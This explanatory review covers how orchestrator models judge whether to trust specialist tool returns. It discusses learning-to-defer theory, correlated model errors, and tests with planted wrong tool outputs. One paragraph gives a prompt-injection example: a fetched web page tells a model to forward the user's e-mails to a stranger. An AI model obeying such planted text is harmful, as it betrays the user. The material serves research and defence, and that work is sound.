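# Training orchestrator models to decide when to rely on specialist tools

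## What an orchestrator does with the answers of its tools

An orchestrator is an AI model, usually a large language model, that hands parts of a task to other programs and then writes the final answer itself. The programs it calls are specialist tools, such as an image classifier, a search engine, a calculator, or a second language model with medical training. The output of a tool call is a tool return. Developers build systems this way because a specialist is often better at its own job than a general model, and because they can add or swap a tool without retraining everything else. But many specialist tools are trained models that make errors, so an orchestrator will routinely receive wrong returns, and the quality of its answer depends on how it handles them.

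*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* by Huai, Yang and Li (2026) describes a case in which a language model that can also process images receives a chest X-ray and a multiple-choice question about it. The model calls both of its tools, the medical vision models MedGemma and Lingshu. MedGemma returns the correct conclusion with no explanation, while Lingshu returns an incorrect one supported by a detailed analysis.

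The orchestrator picks a tool from a list of descriptions the developer has put in its instructions. It then writes a call, a short structured piece of text that names the tool and supplies the inputs. Software outside the model detects the call, runs the tool and adds the output to the text, and the orchestrator continues writing from there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents this as a loop that repeats until the model produces a response with no call. The orchestrator therefore receives the output as more text in the same sequence, and nothing in the loop marks it as true or false.

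After its tools respond, an orchestrator can adopt a tool's answer as part of its own, check it by calling another tool or going back to the image, override it in favour of a different answer, or tell the user that the tools disagree and the answer is in doubt. In the X-ray case, an untrained orchestrator with the same two tools chose Lingshu's answer. Huai and colleagues suspect it did so because Lingshu's analysis was longer, which is plausible, though a single example cannot establish it. The version they had trained, TEA-CXA, adopted MedGemma's answer and overrode Lingshu's. Its training gave it no incentive to tell the user about the doubt, because only its final choice was compared with an answer key and admitting uncertainty earned no credit.

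The X-ray is a conflict case, in which a tool disagrees with the orchestrator or, as here, with another tool. Over-reliance means adopting a wrong return when a better answer was available. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct return, or failing to call a tool that the task needed. The untrained orchestrator made both errors when it accepted Lingshu's wrong answer and rejected MedGemma's correct one. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a return when, and only when, the tool is more likely to be right than the alternatives. A fixed ranking of the tools will not achieve this. Lingshu was the better tool over the 618 test questions, with 70.2% correct against MedGemma's 66.7%, so always following the stronger tool would have given the wrong answer for this X-ray. The upper limit is a perfect chooser, usually called an oracle in papers, which is a hypothetical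 selector that picks a right answer whenever any available source has one.

### Calling, choosing and believing

Tool use involves three decisions: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and whether to believe the result. A model can be good at the first two and bad at the third, and common tests make this easy to miss. Lambert lists the usual measures as correct tool names and arguments, valid formatting, and completion of the whole task. A model could score perfectly on names, arguments and formatting while copying every wrong tool result into its answer. Those errors would lower its task completion score, but the score alone wouldn't identify them as the cause.

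Checking the format of a tool's answer can also give false confidence. *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant in which a language model, with no additional training, emits control words from a closed list. A fixed program validates those words, passes the job to a vision or speech model, and checks that the answer has the expected format. A wrong description of a photograph would pass if it were formatted correctly. The system also stores each answer under a fingerprint of the image and reuses it in later turns to avoid a second call, so an early mistake could persist for as long as the user keeps asking about that image.

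Deciding whether to believe a tool's output is also different from deciding whether to obey it. A web page that a search tool fetches may contain a sentence telling the model to forward the user's e-mails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the defence is to give text from a tool no authority to issue orders, however accurate it may be. Whether to accept a vision model's reading of an X-ray depends instead on the evidence that the reading is correct, so an orchestrator could ignore every planted command and still adopt every wrong diagnosis. This discussion covers only whether what tools return is true.

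### The training methods in brief

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The methods below all come after that stage.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the responses it should produce, making those responses more likely. For an orchestrator, each example is a whole transcript, including tool calls and the results they return. Lambert notes that developers normally exclude the tool's output from the training loss, so that the model learns to write calls and answers rather than imitate the tool.

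Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. Two responses to the same input, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. A reward model is a separate network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a single score. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two responses' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about 73%.

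In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. RLHF also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) set out the sequence that became standard, which is supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and then reinforcement learning against that reward model.

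Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that training directly on the preference pairs can reach the same goal if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. The method raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. In the X-ray case, the two responses in a pair might share the same image and tool outputs, with one adopting MedGemma's conclusion and the other adopting Lingshu's.

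*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and each attempt is weighted by how its score compares with the others. The weight is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose an orchestrator makes eight attempts at the X-ray question. In two it adopts MedGemma's answer and scores 1, and in six it adopts Lingshu's and scores 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight had adopted Lingshu's answer, every score would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

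GRPO can use scores from any source. *DeepSeekMath* took them from a reward model, whose training data came from checking whether answers were correct. Many later systems use an outcome reward, a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. No person rates anything during such a run, so the only human contribution is what went into the answer key.

Lambert roughly divides tool-use training among three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of calls and which tool to select, preference training can improve the decision between calling a tool and answering directly, and reinforcement learning suits long tasks in which success shows only at the end. Lambert does not list judging whether a tool's answer is true as a separate skill. If a model learns to do this, it does so as a by-product of learning to answer correctly.

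### From WebGPT to trained orchestrators

Deciding which tool results to believe was already a problem for an early OpenAI system that learned from human judgements. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions with a text-only web browser, taking most of the questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then composed an answer from the question and its quotations. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The quotations made the comparisons practical because raters could check whether a source supported a claim without researching the topic from scratch.

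The best version was trained to imitate the human demonstrations and generated 64 answers to each question, from which a reward model selected one. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. They preferred this best-of-64 method to imitation alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little.

It is unclear how much WebGPT learned about which pages to trust. Raters were told to look for trustworthy references and recorded additional annotations, but only their overall verdict (better, worse or equal) was used in training. WebGPT answered questions that play on common misconceptions more truthfully than GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to a preference for reliable sources, which they say came partly from their instructions and partly from Bing's own filtering, so training doesn't explain all of it.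 WebGPT also sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

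The best-known systems of 2023 did not train the orchestrator. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, March 2023) connected ChatGPT to 22 vision models using only written descriptions, which gave each tool's name, the situations it suits, its input and output formats, and sometimes an example. The language model received only file names and the tools' text outputs, not the images themselves. It tended to invent the contents of pictures, so the prompt included instructions to use tools "rather than imagination" and to be "loyal" to their outputs. This rule is reasonable for an orchestrator that cannot see, because it has little to check a tool's output against except another tool's output, but following it means accepting wrong outputs too. *MM-REACT* (2023) likewise prompted ChatGPT to call a pool of vision experts, for instance to read several receipts and add up the cost of a trip, where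 a single misread figure would go straight into the total.

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, widened the choice to the models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Their system shortlisted models by number of downloads, on the theory that popularity is some indication of quality, and a language model then chose one from the descriptions. One sample plan, for a question about what animal is in a picture and what it is doing, runs four different models on the same image. If the four disagreed, the language model had to resolve the disagreement when it merged the results, with help from any probabilities the tools attached. Human experts evaluated the system on 130 requests, but their judgements were not used to train it. With GPT-3.5 as the orchestrator, they found 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices reasonable, and counted 63% of the requests as resolved. None of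 these figures separately measures how the orchestrator handled wrong answers from its tools.

Researchers knew about this gap. The survey *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which calls the orchestrator a "controller", listed conflicts between sources of knowledge as an open research topic and warned that they make a model's predictions unreliable.

By 2025 developers were training models to orchestrate tools. Some of these models only choose the tool, like the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which sends a request to one model or another. Others also read the tools' answers and continue working with them. TEA-CXA does this with two X-ray models, and the eight-billion-parameter orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) does it with search engines, code interpreters and much larger language models. Calling a stronger model creates a different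 problem from the one in Visual ChatGPT, whose orchestrator could not view the images its tools processed. An orchestrator that calls a stronger model can read the whole problem, but its own opinion is a poor check on the stronger model's answer.

The training signal has changed as well. WebGPT learned from thousands of human comparisons. TEA-CXA learned from exact matches with an answer key, and Su and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether final answers were correct, on training tasks written largely by language models. These signals are cheaper and more consistent than human ratings, but they barely measure how the orchestrator decides whether to believe a tool's answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, an orchestrator that ignores a tool's correct answer and guesses right gets the same reward as one that weighed the tool's answer properly.

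## When a tool's answer should be accepted

After its tools respond, an orchestrator must choose between two or more candidate answers. If all wrong answers are equally bad, it should choose the one most likely to be right given everything it can see. Calibrated reliance therefore means accepting a tool's answer when it is more likely to be right than the best alternative, whether that is the orchestrator's own answer or another tool's.

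Whether an orchestrator accepts a tool's answer matters only when the two disagree, since otherwise the final answer is the same either way. The accuracy gained by always accepting the tool's answer, compared with never accepting it, is therefore the share of questions on which they disagree multiplied by the tool's accuracy minus the orchestrator's on those questions. To do better than either policy, the orchestrator has to judge in which disagreements to accept the tool's answer.

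### A worked example

Suppose an orchestrator answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. Its tool is right 95% of the time on type A questions and 60% of the time on type B. The two types are equally common, and the orchestrator's errors are independent of the tool's.

| Policy | Type A | Type B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never accept | 75% | 75% | 75% |
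| Accept only on type A | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Perfect chooser | 98.75% | 90% | 94.4% |

On type A questions, the tool is right and the orchestrator wrong 0.95 × 0.25, or 23.75%, of the time. The reverse happens 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75%, of the time, so the tool is right in 86% of type A conflicts. On type B questions, only the tool is right 15% of the time and only the orchestrator is right 30% of the time, so the tool is right in just 33% of conflicts. The orchestrator should therefore accept the tool's answer on type A and override it on type B. If it cannot tell the types apart, its best policy is to accept every answer, because the tool is right in 53% of all conflicts.

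The perfect chooser misses only the questions that both sources get wrong, and it scores 9.4 points higher than the best rule. The tool is wrong in 14% of type A conflicts, and an orchestrator given only the question type can't distinguish those conflicts from the rest. The gap therefore doesn't show that the rule is badly applied, and closing it requires information beyond the question type.

An orchestrator can also accept the tool's answers at the right rate and still gain very little. If it accepted them on a random half of the questions, it would accept as often as the best rule does but score only 76.3%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which concerns people who receive advice from an AI, distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

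### When another check is worth its price

An orchestrator can often get more evidence by calling another tool or asking a person. A check has value only if one of its possible results would change the final decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

Suppose the example also has a third tool that is right 80% of the time on both types, again with independent errors. In a type B conflict, the orchestrator would otherwise keep its own answer, which is right 67% of the time. If the third tool agrees with the first, the first tool's chance of being right rises from 33% to 67%, so the orchestrator should switch. Checking with the third tool raises the orchestrator's accuracy on these conflicts from 67% to 80%. In a type A conflict, the orchestrator would otherwise accept the first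 tool's answer, which is right 86% of the time. If the third tool contradicts the first, that figure falls to 61%, which is still above half, so the orchestrator gives the same answer as before. The check therefore doesn't improve accuracy on type A conflicts.

Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the current best answer is right with probability q and an independent check is right with probability r. The check adds r − q to accuracy if r is larger than q, and nothing otherwise. Running it is worthwhile when that gain, multiplied by the loss from a wrong answer, exceeds the cost of the check. Using the third tool only in type B conflicts would raise the overall score from 85% to 88% and would require calling it on 22.5% of questions.

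A check can be justified even when the orchestrator and the first tool agree. On type B questions, their shared answer is right 82% of the time, so a check that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy on these answers by 8 percentage points. Cases where they disagree determine which available answer to choose, but an orchestrator that checked only those cases would miss the errors it shares with its tool.

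Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for when to use a stronger check if several are available. In their model, the losses it is expected to prevent by catching more errors must exceed the extra resources it uses. They also consider a lightweight check that depends on the tool it is supposed to test. This check becomes less valuable as the orchestrator assigns a higher probability to the tool being faulty. The best policy then switches to an independent check, or to no check if the independent one would use more resources than it saves. Their main tests are simulations that share the model's assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about real systems.

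Some decisions also allow the orchestrator to decline to act. Wang and colleagues study agents that act on stored information that may be out of date, such as a customer's address. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is wrong, declining to ship costs 1 unit, and a check that is right 90% of the time costs 0.1. Under their formulas, the best action depends on how much a misdirected parcel would cost. The agent should ship without checking if that cost is below 2 units, and check first if it is between 2 and 32. Above 32, it should decline without checking, because the risk remaining after a confirming result would be too high for the check to be worthwhile.

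Current models often run checks they don't need. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. They calculated the best action at every step from the stated probabilities and costs, so the scoring involved no human ratings. In the scenarios about testing a partner before replacing part of a team, the models ran 108 unneeded tests, 61 of which would have had no value even without the fee. In one case, six of the seven models ran a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046 but had a fee of 0.30. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

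### Learning to defer

A closely related rule applies to classifiers that can pass a case to another decision-maker. In earlier work on "rejection learning", a model could decline to predict, for a fixed penalty, whenever it was unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that a fixed penalty is appropriate only if whoever takes over is equally good on every case. They proposed learning to defer, which scores the model and the outside decision-maker as one system. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, but it should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at it. Similarly, an orchestrator's low confidence in its own answer is not sufficient reason to accept a tool's.

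Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best policy defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right on a given input as the model's most likely answer. Gradient-based training can't directly minimise the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. This loss should be consistent, meaning that as it approaches its minimum, the error rate of the whole system does too. A model can minimise an inconsistent loss perfectly and still learn the wrong rule for deferring.

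Their loss gives a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels. The outputs are positive shares that sum to 1. For each training example the loss is

−log(share of the correct label) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

At the minimum, each label's share equals its probability divided by 1 + p, where p is the expert's probability of being right. The share of "defer" is p / (1 + p), so the action with the largest share is still the best one. In the worked example, if the orchestrator is 75% sure of its answer on every question, the shares on type A are 0.38 for its preferred answer, 0.13 for the other and 0.49 for "defer", so it defers. On type B they are 0.47, 0.16 and 0.38, so it gives its own answer.

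Alternatives to the joint loss can perform worse. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the loss of Madras and colleagues to many classes and proved that the result is inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained with this loss learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant. Another approach trains one model to answer and a second to predict whether the expert is right, then defers if the second is more confident. This method is consistent but can need more data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert that knew five of the ten classes, it reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the joint loss. The two performed about equally well on a set of tweets labelled for offensive language. All of these experiments used the correct answers and a record of the expert's answers for training,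 and most of the experts were simulated.

The rule extends easily to several experts. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, show that the model should answer for itself if it is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise defer to the expert most likely to be right. They also want the probability estimates to be calibrated, so that among the cases where an expert is given a 70% chance of being right, it is right 70% of the time. The shared outputs of the earlier loss make this difficult. An expert's estimated probability is its "defer" share divided by 1 minus the sum of all the "defer" shares, and the result can exceed 1. If two tools had shares of 0.45 and 0.30, the first tool's estimated probability of being right would be 180%. Verma and colleagues avoid this by using a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. *Principled Approaches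 for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) later derived a general family of losses that includes Mozannar and Sontag's as the one-expert case.

Consistency describes where training should end up given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, but not how training behaves along the way. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems when all experts share one set of outputs. Examples that many experts get right produce larger updates, so adding a redundant expert can disturb the classifier. A proposed fix rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert, but it lowers the scores of all other correct experts and can eliminate a rare specialist. The paper's own loss gives each expert a separate output, as Verma and colleagues' does, but keeps the classifier's labels as a single distribution.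 It beat the standard shared loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images with known labels. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses limited flexibility by proving guarantees for restricted classes of model.

The theory also covers paying for information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses both an expert and a source for that expert to consult. As with checks, a source is worth consulting for a given expert exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. They also show that multiplying together a loss for each decision, though a natural approach, can favor the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with it, and another has 0.20 either way. The first is the better choice because the system can skip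 the source, but the product favors the second because the first expert's high loss with the source still counts against it.

Learning-to-defer systems choose an expert before seeing its answer, whereas an orchestrator usually sees the tool's answer before deciding whether to accept it, and that answer is evidence. Suppose the type B tool answers "yes" on a fifth of questions and is right on 90% of those, while its "no" answers are right only 52.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 60%, below the orchestrator's own 75% on type B questions, so a system that had to choose in advance would never use it. An orchestrator that sees the answer first could accept each "yes", override each conflicting "no", and raise its type B score to 78%.

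### When the sources share their mistakes

The worked example assumed independent errors, but models that learned from similar data often fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for how often two sources are wrong together:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The total can never exceed the smaller error rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two sources are both wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent and on as many as 5% if they overlap completely.

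If the orchestrator's and the tool's errors in the worked example have a correlation of 0.3, then when the two agree on a type B question, they are right 76% of the time instead of 82%. The perfect chooser's score drops from 94.4% to 89.8%. Accepting the tool's answer only on type A questions still scores 85%, because that score depends only on how accurate each source is by itself. Better judgement could therefore add at most 4.8 points, down from 9.4. If the errors overlapped as much as the error rates allow, it could add nothing.

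Measured correlations between models' errors are large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better tools may be less useful as checks on one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also scored against known answers, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

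Choosing tools from different developers does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge claims already labelled true or false. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose slightly. In the worst measurement, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

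*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit, based on this, for any system that selects among existing answers. The system's largest possible gain over the best single source is that source's error rate minus the rate at which every source is wrong. In the original example, the tool's answer is wrong on 22.5% of questions and both sources are wrong on 5.6%, so the largest possible gain is 16.9 points. With three or more sources, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail. Chen found that 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations, but that estimate rests on only 17 problems. The limit applies only to selection, so an orchestrator that works out a new answer from what the sources return could exceed it.

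### What the orchestrator can see

All of these probabilities depend on what the orchestrator can see when it decides. The most direct signal is the tool's stated confidence, which helps if it is calibrated and varies from case to case. If a tool reports 90% confidence in every answer, the orchestrator can't use that figure to tell which answers to reject.

In the example, using the tool's record by question type raised the score from 77.5% to 85%. This requires enough past cases with known answers. If a tool has been right on 12 of 20 type B questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so 20 cases are too few to establish that the orchestrator's own 75% is better.

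Agreement from other tools is evidence for an answer, but the orchestrator should discount it because tools can share errors. The orchestrator can also ask one tool a question in two opposite forms, a method Gorbett and colleagues use to find errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. The method misses a model that gets both claims backwards, since its answers are consistent. Even together, such signals may fall well short of a perfect chooser. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested the usual ones and found that they closed at most about a third of the gap.

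The orchestrator's own view of the input can reveal an error that every tool has made, but how much weight it deserves depends on what the orchestrator can examine. A text-only orchestrator cannot see an X-ray, so it can answer a question about one only from the question's wording, any case notes, and general knowledge of how common each finding is. It may notice that a tool's answer contradicts the notes, but in most conflicts about what the image shows, the best alternative will be another tool's answer.

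## Testing whether a model trusts its tools too much or too little

To judge an orchestrator's reliance on a tool, a researcher needs to see what it does when the tool is right and when the tool is wrong. The researcher records the orchestrator's answer to each question without the tool, then asks again and supplies a tool output known to be correct or corrupted. They then check the unaided answer and the tool output against an answer key, which puts each question into one of four cases: both are right, only the orchestrator is right, only the tool is right, or both are wrong.

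Type B questions from the worked example illustrate the scoring. The orchestrator is right on 75% of them and the tool on 60%, with independent errors. Suppose the orchestrator keeps its own answer on 210 of the 300 questions that only it got right, and adopts the tool's answer on 105 of the 150 that only the tool got right.

| Who is right | Questions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 450 |
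| Only the orchestrator | 300 | 210 |
| Only the tool | 150 | 105 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 765 |

The model scored 76.5%. It over-relied on the tool on 90 questions and under-relied on it on 45, in each case 30% of the questions where that error was possible.

Accuracy alone would not show any of this. A model that kept all 300 of its correct answers but adopted only 15 of the tool's 150 would also score 76.5%, as would a model that adopted all 150 but kept only 165 of its 300. The first model needs to accept more of the tool's returns and the second needs to accept fewer, so a developer who saw only accuracy could easily train either one in the wrong direction.

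Counting how often the model agrees with the tool doesn't solve the problem. An orchestrator that ignored the tool would still agree with it on 55% of type B questions, because the two often reach the same answer independently. Researchers who study how people take advice from AI have run into the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure reliance, uses a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

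*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore looks only at cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. It reports how often people accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer against wrong advice. Both rates are 70% for the model in the table. Its switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which it moved to the tool's answer, is 195 out of 450, or 43%. A model that switched on a random 43% of disagreements would score lower, at 68.5%. The model in the table is therefore somewhat able to distinguish good tool answers from bad ones, although it scores only 1.5 points more than it would by ignoring the tool.

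### Choices in building the test

According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, recording the model's unaided answer first lets the researcher measure how accurate the model and the tool are separately, and set a benchmark for how well the two could do if their information were combined optimally. Without that record, when a wrong final answer matches the tool's, the researcher can't tell whether the model relied on the tool too much or would have missed the question anyway.

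*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) ran the four-case test on 542 factual questions with verified answers. Each model had to give its best guess without the tool, because allowing "I don't know" left some of the four cases nearly empty. The tool then returned the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer of the same type, an error message or nothing. Two annotators reviewed the questions and the tool's wrong answers, but the scores come from comparing the model's responses with the answer key.

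The four instruction-tuned models in the study, with seven to nine billion parameters each, followed the tool almost regardless of what it returned. When only the tool was right, they followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases, so they would have scored well on a benchmark that tested only such cases. But when only their own answer was right, they kept it in just 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When neither was right, they repeated the tool's wrong answer 78.4% to 86.0% of the time.

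On open questions like these, both sources can be wrong in different ways, and then neither answer is worth giving. The same annotators chose the best response in 100 conflict scenarios without knowing which source was right. They generally preferred responses that mentioned the disagreement, and when both sources were wrong, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty. But when they examined 120 responses that models wrote after a tool returned a wrong result, they found none that acknowledged a conflict.

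The four models declined to answer after an error message 74% to 99% of the time, so a model that handles explicit tool failures well can still handle wrong results badly. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answers slightly more often (21%) and followed correct tool results 96% of the time, but it declined after an error message only 44% of the time. It was also a newer model running in a compressed form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

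Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on the results. Varlamov and colleagues asked every question with three different wordings, and the rate at which each model kept its correct answers varied by 7 to 15 points. Qwen2.5-7B ranked highest on one wording and lowest on another. A ranking of models by how much they trust tools is therefore unreliable if it comes from a single prompt.

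Evaluators also have to decide what counts as evidence that the model rejected a tool's result. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that receive a corrupted calculator result and later use a different, often correct, number without calling the calculator again or saying that it was wrong. A program that searched the transcript for objections would miss these overrides. Comparing the model's final answer with the tool's result is more reliable, provided the result contains an answer.

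A tool can also mislead by failing to report a problem, as when a program that scans code for security flaws misses one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that use such scanners, adopts a distinction from research on human operators between errors of commission, which come from following wrong advice, and errors of omission, which come from missing a problem that the aid did not flag. A test built only from false positives would not measure errors of omission.

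### Would the model do better with no tool?

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model given bad search results would have done better with no information at all. A drop in accuracy alone would not be very informative, since almost any system does worse with bad information. The team kept the prompt, available actions and number of steps the same, and varied only whether a search returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. They scored the answers using the answer keys from existing benchmarks.

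On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with faithful evidence, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 when its searches returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, out of 100. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. In a small trial on school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% when a calculator returned correct results, 52% with no results and 14% when the results were corrupted.

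We can use these figures to estimate how unreliable a tool has to be before a model does better without it. If some share of questions received shuffled evidence and the rest received faithful evidence throughout, Qwen2.5-7B would gain from searching as long as that share was below 56%. For GPT-4o the threshold is 21%, because it answers more questions correctly without the tool and so has less to gain from it. A stronger model therefore has more reason to be selective about its tools.

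The threshold depends on the errors persisting. When only an early result was misleading and later searches could return faithful pages, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. A test that corrupts every search result therefore measures the worst case for an agent that can search again.

### Planted errors in three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of over-reliance so far. It tested 14 models on tasks using a web search tool, a sub-agent (a second language model that handles part of the job) and a code executor. For each tool, they took a correct result and changed only the part that mattered to the answer.

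The search task used 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. In the plausible version, the wrong answer was a real value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. In a second version, it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor. In a third, it was made up, such as the name "Teslan Fengrave".

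In the sub-agent test, the orchestrator had to summarise papers and novels from the sub-agent's five-sentence reports, without seeing the documents. To corrupt a report plausibly, the researchers replaced one main claim with a false one. In the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, they described the design as using convolution instead of attention. In the code executor test, the tool ran programs for 300 single-step arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

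The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the planted content reached the final answer. For search, the denominator is the cases in which the model received that content in its results, and for arithmetic it is all scheduled runs. The displacement rate is the adoption rate on items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The paper calls this the "override rate", which reverses the term's usual meaning. The table gives averages over the 14 models for plausible corruption.

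| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

A program scored the arithmetic cases by matching numbers. For the other tasks, a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged whether an answer contained the planted content, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The model agreed with the majority of three annotators on 98.5% of 200 search answers and on 94.4% of the 126 summaries for which at least two annotators gave the same label. In both samples it missed more adoptions than it wrongly reported, so the true adoption rates may be slightly higher than the reported ones. The correct answers came from a key, not from the annotators.

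How much a model trusts a tool evidently depends on the tool. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the corrupted arithmetic results but 67.7% of the plausible wrong search answers. Models also responded to how strange the error was, though not always in the obvious way. They adopted unrelated search answers 12.6% of the time but invented ones 36.9% of the time, perhaps because a made-up name looks like an answer to the question. With arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of results that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

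A high adoption rate alone does not show over-reliance. Search tools supply facts that the model lacks, so a model with no good answer of its own is sensible to adopt the tool's, even if it is sometimes wrong. Models adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), as a model with out-of-date knowledge should. The displacement rate partly addresses this problem by counting only questions the model could answer on its own, and it was still above 50% for facts that never change. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II after reading corrupted results.

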